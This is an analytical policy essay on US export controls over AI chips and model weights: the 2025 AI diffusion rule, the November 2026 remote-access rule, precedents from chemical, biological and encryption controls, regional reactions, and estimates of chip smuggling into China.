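A developer can slow the transfer of model weights, but once a copy is outside, inspectors have no physical material to recover. Chip controls then become a second line of defence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that someone who wanted AI to carry out forbidden research would usually need both a capable model's weights and unmonitored chips. That requirement hinders large projects far more than it hinders a group that needs only one server.

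### Chemical, biological and cryptographic precedents

Nuclear history can be instructive for AI policy even if the two cases don't match closely. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that many use nuclear history as a source of concepts or warnings rather than as a template. One warning concerns the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve the American lead. For controlling chips and weights, however, other control regimes may be more useful models.

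The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was written for an industry that is private, worldwide and overwhelmingly peaceful. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a list. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them, and international inspectors can visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the convention's controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, as a strong analogy for governing compute. The analogy is imperfect because making a weapon uses up the precursors, while chips can be used again.

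By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But the convention did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Export controls on precursors, which the Australia Group of supplier countries has coordinated since 1985, cannot catch purchases made within a country. Aum Shinrikyo bought the ingredients for its nerve agent inside Japan, through front companies.

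Biological agents are more like model weights, because a small sample can grow into any amount. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, nevertheless thinks both conventions have probably reduced the weapons' effect on world affairs, partly because scientists could not admit to working on them. He adds that the conventions were easier to agree on because some powerful countries considered these weapons less effective than others they had, which nobody says of AI.

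Smallpox may be the most useful biological example. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the virus with the World Health Organization's approval, and the last known outbreak followed a laboratory escape in Britain in 1978. Developers could guard the weights of a few very dangerous models in a similar way. But guarding the samples is of limited use if someone else can recreate the virus, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail.

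*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", and the history of encryption controls is discouraging. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA algorithm, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Until the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies therefore sold foreigners web browsers with weakened encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of the weakened keys in about eight days. By the time Washington removed most of the restrictions in 2000, programmers in many other countries were writing their own strong encryption.

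Export controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weaker encryption created to comply with those controls, and that attackers could exploit this to intercept connections.

A good programmer can write an encryption program from a published paper, but nobody can reconstruct a frontier model's weights without a great deal of compute. A government therefore has a better chance of containing weights than it ever had of containing RSA, though this advantage largely disappears once the weights are released.

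Exporting countries have also tried to control hacking software together. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, expanded its control list to include tools for making and controlling "intrusion software", which hackers use to break into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered the tools they used to find and report flaws. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule in 2015 and withdrew it after the same complaint. Wassenaar members narrowed the wording in 2017, but BIS didn't issue its own version until 2021.

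## What did the 2025 AI diffusion rule do?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved faster on AI than it had on hacking tools, and it did not wait for other countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. Sending an advanced AI chip to any country would require a licence or a specific exemption. The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before that date BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

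The rule came two months before *Superintelligence Strategy* and contained much of what Hendrycks and colleagues would call compute security, including worldwide licensing, regular chip inventories and checks on chip disposal. The main difference is that BIS also rationed chips to most countries on good terms with the United States.

### Three groups of countries

The licence requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to some less powerful chips with high performance for their size. BIS widened its foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Brazil would also need American permission.

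The most favoured group was the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said that these governments had taken measures against diversion (moving controlled chips to forbidden buyers or countries) and that their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common interests. A company based in one of these places could buy any number of chips there without a licence. It only had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough compute to train a very large model.

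For arms-embargoed states, Macau and companies based there, BIS changed nothing. Applications still faced a presumption of denial.

Every other country fell into a middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the group at approximately 120 countries, though subtracting the other two groups from the membership of the United Nations leaves about 150. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, notes that it included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. It also included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and the Baltic states. Harithas suspects that countries were unofficially judged on whether their own export enforcement was as strict as Washington's.

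Some countries in the middle group gained from the rule. Since 2023, buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule gave them new ways to obtain chips without one. Buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Poland were worse off, because they had not needed a licence before.

### The limits in TPP and in chips

BIS set its limits in TPP, so that they would still mean something after Nvidia replaced the H100. Dividing by the H100's exact score of about 15,831 turns them into numbers of chips. For the national allocation, the total that a middle-group country could normally import under licence from 2025 to 2027:

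790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,900

| Limit for middle-group countries | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| National allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| The same, with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | about 99,800 |
| Approved national company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | about 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | about 270,000 |
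| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

Officials would presume in favour of approving each application until a country had used up its allocation, and would refuse applications after that. A government could have its allocation raised by up to 100% if it assured Washington that it would protect the chips.

Harithas argues that these limits were tighter than they looked, because 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or 13,000 of the GB300s after that. This is a little misleading, since the smaller number of chips would do the same amount of work. But a country with a fixed allocation would still fall further behind frontier developers, who use more compute every year.

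Companies could avoid the national allocation by becoming "validated end users", which meant accepting American security conditions in return for standing permission to import. Companies based in the most favoured group could apply for the universal authorisation, one of two versions, and build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed states. They could put no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the favoured group and no more than 7% in any one country there, and American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s would therefore have had to keep at least 250,000 at home and could have placed up to 125,000 in the middle group, with at most 35,000 in any one country.

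These shares may have required companies to move few of their existing chips. Harithas cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put more than half of AI data-centre capacity in the United States and more than three-quarters in the favoured group as a whole. The shares would mostly have limited where companies could expand.

Companies based in the middle group could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one country at a time. The last three rows of the table show their ceilings. BIS set these about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Chips under these ceilings did not count against the national allocation, and several approved companies could operate in the same country. By 2027 a single approved company could have held more than six times a country's ordinary allocation (5,064 ÷ 790 ≈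 6.4). A middle-group country could therefore have had a great deal of compute, as long as companies approved by Washington controlled it.

### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose that a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese owners wanted to open a data centre with 20,000 H100s in late 2025. At the price Harithas assumes, the chips would cost about $500 million. Before the rule the company could have bought them without a licence. Their combined TPP is:

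20,000 × 15,831 ≈ 317 million

The small-order exemption would cover about 1,700 of the chips that year. For the rest, the company's supplier could apply for an ordinary licence with a firm purchase order. Officials would presume approval, but a licence for all 20,000 would use 40% of Malaysia's allocation to the end of 2027. If two rivals of the same size had already applied, too little would be left for the company's order.

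The company could instead seek a national authorisation, with a ceiling of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025. It would have to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in embargoed states, which in practice mostly meant Chinese companies. It would also have to give BIS a list of its customers, report its stock of chips twice a year, and explain how it could verify that the chips were still in Malaysia. The security conditions included a ban on windows in the server rooms. Four federal departments would review the application. The company would probably also need the Malaysian government to reach an understanding with the US government, though the rule is inconsistent about whether this was compulsory.

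All this takes time, and the owner of a half-built data centre usually has loans to repay. Harithas expected many owners to give up and lease their buildings to American cloud companies, which could fill them with chips under a universal authorisation. The American company with 500,000 chips could have supplied all 20,000 and stayed well under its 7% limit.

### The control on model weights

Chip limits don't stop someone from copying a finished model, so BIS added an entry to its control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. That threshold was about 2.6 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1, and no existing model met it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). BIS reasoned that controlling weaker models would achieve nothing because they were already stored around the world.

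Companies based in the favoured group could keep such weights in any country outside Macau and the embargoed states, if the building met security standards. Anyone else faced a presumption of denial. To prevent slow theft, one standard required operators to narrow an interface to a few well-defined functions if it could leak the whole file within six months. For a file the size of Llama 3.1, 405 gigabytes, that means a leak rate of about 26 kilobytes per second.

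The control applied abroad based on the chips used. If a developer in India trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips, BIS claimed authority over the weights. BIS also tried to stop developers from using distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities, as a way around the control. When more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the compute used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were secret, the developer also had to count the compute used to train it.

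BIS exempted open-weight models, however much compute had gone into them, for several reasons. It did not normally require licences for published material, it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Those benefits included letting small companies build on the models and independent researchers study their safety.

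The exemption also moved the threshold for closed models. BIS would not control a closed model trained with less compute than it would take, using published methods, to match the best open one. In effect:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the compute needed to match the best open-weight model

If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models below that threshold could be exported freely. Better training methods could not lower the threshold again. This makes sense, because nobody has a reason to steal a model when they can download an equally good one. But it means BIS was protecting only the lead of closed models over open ones. Once an open model had a dangerous ability, the control could no longer keep that ability from anyone who wanted it.

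People could also retrain open models extensively without losing the exemption. The rule allowed at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ further operations, about two-thirds of the total Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A group that wanted to teach an open model more virology would need far less computation.

Harithas points out that this arrangement gives some developers a perverse incentive to publish their models' weights. If a developer in a middle-group country trained a very large model on American chips, the weights would come under American control unless the developer published them. A rule that rewards publication is worse than no rule at keeping AI from terrorists, at least for models with dangerous skills.

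### Small orders and single servers

BIS said the amounts ordered under the small-order exemption "do not present significant national security risks". This is a reasonable judgement for training. If 1,700 H100s ran at about 40% of their peak speed, they would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A country's full allocation of 49,900, working together, would take about two months.

For running a model, the exemption is enormous. One buyer's yearly quota would fill more than 200 of the eight-chip servers that can run Llama 3.1:

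1,700 ÷ 8 ≈ 212

Sellers had to notify BIS in advance only about shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, roughly 200 H100s or 25 servers. For smaller shipments, they sent BIS the buyer's signed certificate within 30 days of the shipment. The exemption excluded forbidden users, including designated terrorists, but a front company would presumably sign the certificate anyway. In the favoured group, reporting began at a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, so a seller supplying one server to a small German company would not have had to report it to BIS.

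A group could also use AI without buying chips, since BIS placed no new restrictions on using models over the internet and let approved data centres rent out chips for running them. These choices were sensible for a policy about frontier training, because tighter rules would have burdened thousands of universities and ordinary businesses. But they also meant that the rule did little to stop a terrorist group from using somebody else's model.

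### How much of the rule was about terrorists?

BIS begins its explanation with dangers that could come from almost anyone. It warns that AI could help "non-experts" make chemical or biological weapons, and cites a Department of Homeland Security finding that AI may lower the barriers for "both state and non-state actors". Later it says that limits on chips can reduce the risk of "malicious state and non-state actors" gaining access to advanced models. BIS mentions terrorists in one sentence of the 13-page explanation, where it warns that a terrorist organisation that obtained a model's weights could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities" of the model.

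The smaller embargoed states get even less attention. Iran, North Korea and Syria are named in a parenthesis about an additional control on model weights. Otherwise they fall under "countries of concern", which BIS defines as Country Group D:5 and Macau.

BIS says much more about China. It recounts its controls on China since 2022 and lists ways advanced chips could help the Chinese military, from modernising its forces to designing weapons. Its only evidence of evasion is reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. Many of the conditions for approved companies, such as removing Chinese equipment, make sense mainly as measures against China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the aim as "closing off China's access to advanced computing".

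Counting mentions can mislead, because limiting diversion to China would also have made diversion to Iran harder. BIS also had a goal that did not depend on any particular enemy, which was for the most advanced models to spread in stages so that people could learn about each generation's risks and prepare for them. Still, a national cap of 50,000 chips makes sense only against somebody who might assemble a huge cluster, and among the embargoed states that mostly meant China.

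### Supporters and opponents

The rule's defenders also based their case mainly on competition with China. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to go ahead with it. In an April 2025 submission, Anthropic argued that the rule would extend the American lead by keeping powerful AI infrastructure out of China's hands and letting the United States set standards for the technology.

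Another argument for the rule was administrative, since Washington had previously bargained over large chip sales one at a time. The Emirati company G42 got its chips only after months of negotiation, in which it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. The Carnegie Endowment describes the rule as an attempt to replace such bargaining with a standard procedure, and considers much of its conceptual basis sound.

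Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both companies had sales to lose, and Oracle's planned investment of $6.5 billion in Malaysia would probably have broken the 7% limit. Their main strategic objection was that rationed countries would buy from China instead.

In early 2025 this was not very plausible. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its advanced AI chips. SemiAnalysis expected China to produce 1.8 million of Huawei's main AI chips by the end of the year, while American companies installed 14.3 million mostly better ones in the United States alone. China was still smuggling in foreign chips to meet its own needs. American officials had a good case that they had leverage, though they conceded it might not last.

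Harithas raises a subtler objection, that middle-group countries might build modest AI industries of their own, good enough to make them less dependent on Washington, without turning to China. Few of them were likely to train a frontier model anyway, but he thinks being forbidden to try is different from being unlikely to succeed. The Carnegie Endowment shares some of this concern, though it expected the rule's direct effects to fall on the few countries with the ambition and the means to build major data centres.

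On the day BIS announced the rule, the European Commission said that it was concerned about the limits on some EU member states, and that selling chips freely to the whole EU was in America's interest. Ten EU members were in the favoured group and 17 were not, although the EU is a single market. A German company's sale of AI chips to a customer in Poland would have counted as a re-export under American law.

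## What has replaced the diffusion rule?

When BIS abandoned the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it promised a replacement. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. The replacement took 18 months. Until then, the diffusion rule stayed in the printed regulations, while the US government made policy through deals with individual governments, a new licensing standard for China and several guidance documents.

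BIS issued the first of these documents on the day it withdrew the rule. It warned that anyone using Huawei's AI chips might be breaking American export law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. It also warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to let a customer based in an arms-embargoed state train a model on American chips, if they knew the model would serve military intelligence or a programme for weapons of mass destruction.

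### Deals with the Gulf states

Donald Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day. During his visit, Nvidia agreed to sell several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a new state-owned AI company. In the United Arab Emirates, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus that the Emirati company G42 would build. Its planned capacity is five gigawatts, more than 400 times what Meta's 16,000 H100s draw. According to press reports, a preliminary understanding would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the Emirates promised stronger protections against diversion and said they would finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own.

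These deals required no new regulation. BIS had required licences for both countries since 2023, so officials only had to approve the applications. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At the conversion rate that Harithas uses, each company's share comes to:

35,000 × (50,000 ÷ 13,000) ≈ 135,000 H100 equivalents

That is nearly three times what the diffusion rule would normally have allowed a whole country to import by the end of 2027. It is about a third more than an approved national company could have held at the end of 2025, though well below the ceiling for the end of 2026. So the approvals were not much looser than the old limits. The bigger change was that no published limit applied to the Gulf deals, which brought back the case-by-case bargaining that the diffusion rule was meant to replace.

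### H200s for China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its standard for approving sales of some chips to China. Since October 2022 it had presumed against approving them. It began considering applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read and write data in its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. Its TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H100's and more than six times that of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under the earlier controls. The H200 also has more and faster memory than the H100. The newer B200 is too powerful to qualify.

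BIS attached conditions to these licences. The seller has to show that the exports will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that those customers need. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep parties on American blacklists from using the chips remotely. The US government collects a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China.

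The screening condition requires Chinese companies to enforce American blacklists against other Chinese organisations, and American officials would struggle to check whether they do. The 50% cap is also strange as a nonproliferation measure. If Nvidia sells 400,000 H200s to American customers, it may sell up to 200,000 to China, and that quota doubles if American sales double. The cap helps the United States stay ahead, but it does not keep any particular capability out of reach.

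### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement for the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in arms-embargoed states still applied. The diffusion rule had rewritten much of the text around that requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that after May 2025 companies could not be sure which parts of the unenforced rule were still in effect, including parts that restated earlier guidance.

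The guidance covered buying chips but not renting them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS reasoned that nothing is exported, because the customer receives the results of a calculation while the hardware stays where it is. It reaffirmed this view in 2014.

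This was a sensible way to treat ordinary cloud services in 2009. By 2026 it meant that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy a single H100, but could generally rent thousands of them from a Singaporean data centre.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the rule.

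The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule appeared during a controversy over Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that US officials suspect of breaking the chip controls, but it does not name Megaspeed as a reason. Because of an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", so the phrase covers ordinary AI chips and has little to do with superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues use the word.

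**Remote access.** A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed state, or to their subsidiaries. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking. Officials will review applications case by case.

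The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later wants to rent a large number to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must first get a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily switch off chips in another country, but an operator that expects to need Nvidia's next generation has a good reason to comply. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster think some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to challenge.

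BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems can use large numbers of AI chips, which can also train other kinds of models. An operator relying on the exemption therefore has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running.

Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) or to transfer them within any of these countries. BIS says all five present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement does not apply when the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and monthly reports cover the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

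Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS has not set out the evidence against each country. The complaint is fair, because the rule doesn't make clear why Brazil belongs with Singapore, whose role in the chip trade is well known. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system, so they have an interest in knowing what it thinks they are doing wrong.

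A companion to the diffusion rule, also from January 2025, made chip manufacturers such as TSMC presume that any advanced processor was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. For example, a trusted packaging company could state that the chip had too few transistors. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show that a chip is not controlled when its designer is based in a country that needs a licence. Without such rules, a company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have them made in Taiwan.

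### What a customer can do below the threshold

The remote-access threshold converts into H100s as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758

It is less than half of what the diffusion rule's small-order exemption would have let one buyer import each year. With newer chips the number is smaller, about 330 B200s.

Someone with 758 H100s is very unlikely to train a frontier model. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would take about four years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 and more than ten to reach 10²⁶ operations. Renting from several unconnected providers might get around the limit, because BIS only adds up the compute within one data centre or across "linked" ones, which share their work and data over a network. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated firms. It would struggle to train one large model across them, since the chips must constantly exchange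 data during training, but it could run separate copies of a finished model at each.

Running models is much easier. The 758 chips would fill 94 eight-chip servers, each able to run the largest version of Llama 3.1. They could also retrain that model. Using the rule of six operations per weight per token, further training on a billion tokens, the equivalent of several thousand books, would need:

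6 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

That would take a little over two hours. A customer could remove a model's safeguards or teach it a specialised subject without coming near the threshold.

BIS says it wants to keep foreign companies from training and running advanced models that could help their governments develop weapons or conduct cyberattacks. A limit of 758 H100s could seriously hinder a large Chinese developer, but it would not affect a terrorist cell that needed only one server, even if the data centre knew the cell was based in an arms-embargoed state.

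### How the new system compares with the three groups

The November rule repeals the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement, along with the national allocations and the limits on where American companies could build. It also restores the licence requirements that applied to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia before 2025. Morrison Foerster's lawyers point out that BIS kept both an exemption for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

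| Buyer's location | Diffusion rule | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 favoured allies and partners | No licence for local companies, after signing a certificate | No licence for most buyers |
| India, Poland, Switzerland | Small orders exempt, larger ones rationed | No licence for most buyers |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Small orders exempt, larger ones rationed | Licence, except for American companies |
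| Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Kazakhstan | Small orders exempt, larger ones rationed | Licence, with large sales negotiated |
| China | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review for chips like the H200, presumption of denial for stronger ones |

The diffusion rule limited how much compute most countries could have, regardless of who used it. The new system has no general ceiling and focuses on a buyer's nationality and customers. An Indian company could now build a cluster far larger than India's allocation would have allowed. Germany and Poland again face the same rules, which resolves the European Commission's complaint about a divided single market.

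The Malaysian cloud company that wanted 20,000 H100s would no longer compete with other companies in Malaysia for a national quota. But its supplier would need a licence for the whole order, and the company would need another to provide more than about 4% of the chips (758 of 20,000) to Chinese customers. An American competitor could fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without a country licence or the old 7% limit, but it would face the same restriction on Chinese customers.

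Small buyers in the five countries have probably lost the most. Under the diffusion rule a Malaysian university could have bought a single eight-chip server without a licence. BIS has now removed the small-order exemption, so the university would now need a licence, even though the purchase poses almost no risk of frontier training.

### What is left of the control on model weights

The November rule deletes entry 4E091, the only US export control written for model weights. Frontier models have very probably passed its compute threshold since January 2025, so BIS repealed the control at about the time it would have begun to matter. The security standards for storing such weights abroad are also gone.

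General export law still applies to weights that a developer keeps secret, much as it does to other unpublished technology, but published weights remain outside the regulations. An American company would need a licence to send secret weights to Iran or North Korea, to a firm on BIS's blacklist, or to anyone it knew would use them for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It would probably not need one for an ordinary Chinese company.

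Few frontier developers want to give a Chinese competitor their model weights, so the lack of a licence requirement may make little practical difference. The loss of the security standards matters more, because although stealing weights is still a crime, American export rules no longer specify how well companies must guard them. The Commerce Department's current rules cover chips but little else that Hendrycks and colleagues want to secure.

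### Reactions

In Washington, critics of China welcomed the November rule. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, calling it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands". Within two days, Beijing had warned of retaliation. Companies have mostly asked what the rule means. Morrison Foerster advises clients to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centres. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) describes calls in Malaysia for better guidance on licences.

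Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to let American officials inspect companies there, as they had inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong promised "clear and firm" action against companies that use Singapore to get around them. He also argued that the trade figures are misleading. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 statistics, but only 1% of the chips were used there, because most go straight from the factory to buyers elsewhere. Those figures show that Singapore isn't hoarding chips, but they are less reassuring about diversion, because its officials are least able to inspect chips that never enter the country.

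Malaysia has more to lose from a slowdown in construction. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US rules, and his ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

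The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from producing chips there for their own markets. He was referring to wider trade negotiations as much as to the November rule, which mainly concerns chips entering Malaysia and who uses them. Five days later he called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said they could affect tens of thousands of workers. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) adds that he was seeking a common position among South-East Asian governments and had begun talks with Singapore on a joint response.

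Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to ship American AI chips out of the country. But CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Johari told parliament the authorities lacked proper records of the chips' buyers and had asked Washington for a list.

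## Whom do the chip rules bind in practice?

The American chip rules treat 21 arms-embargoed states much alike, but they mainly bind China and the countries through which chips reach it. A rule binds a buyer only if it stops or delays a purchase the buyer would otherwise have made, and no other embargoed state both wants AI chips in huge numbers and could have bought them freely without the rules.

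The difference was visible before BIS had written most of the rules. In August 2022 American officials told Nvidia that it would need licences to send its two best chips to China or Russia. Nvidia told investors that it might lose about $400 million of expected sales to China that quarter. It had already stopped selling to Russia, so it had no sales there to lose.

### Demand in China and elsewhere

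The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about 1.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. It had legally imported or made about 1.2 million of them, and smugglers had brought in the rest, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chinese developers prefer American chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examined 22 notable Chinese models whose training hardware was public and found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI attributes much of the reluctance to use Chinese chips to buggy, poorly documented software.

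No other embargoed state has nearly as much computing power. In late 2021 the largest AI supercomputer at Yandex, Russia's main search company, had 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips, equivalent to about 500 H100s. Iran's best-known national supercomputer, Simorgh, opened the same year with less computing power than a couple of modern eight-chip servers. North Korea publishes no figures, but the country generates around 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of less than 3 gigawatts, while the data-centre campus planned in the Emirates would need 5. Haiti, Eritrea and South Sudan struggle to provide even basic electricity.

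Sanctions law already barred most sales to Russia, Iran and North Korea when BIS extended its chip rules from China to the other arms-embargoed states in October 2023. The United States has forbidden Americans to export almost anything to Iran since 1995. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS began refusing nearly all licences to export electronics to Russia, and dozens of allied governments adopted similar controls. In December 2017 the UN Security Council, with China voting in favour, prohibited all countries from supplying North Korea with machinery and electrical equipment, customs categories that include servers and chips.

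### How many chips reach China anyway

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner names Epoch AI and CNAS as the groups that have modelled the trade but doesn't attribute the figure to either. The figure is consistent with Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips. The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, though an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later used it to project a figure for 2025.

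| Estimate | Period | Chips: median (90% range) | H100 equivalents: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| CNAS, extended by ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

"Over 450,000" is a mid-range estimate, and the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

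Epoch AI's researchers estimated total chip smuggling into China in two ways. First, they took the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, discounted them for exaggeration and for chips that may never have arrived, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents. Second, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, they assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, for a median of about 700,000. The published figure averages the two estimates.

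The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, since both draw on much of the same journalism. Most of the uncertainty at the export end comes from one number, the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's median for it is 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range runs from 10% to 80%. Suppose that 150,000 H100 equivalents from the known cases really did reach China. The total would then be:

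- at 10% detection: 150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,500,000
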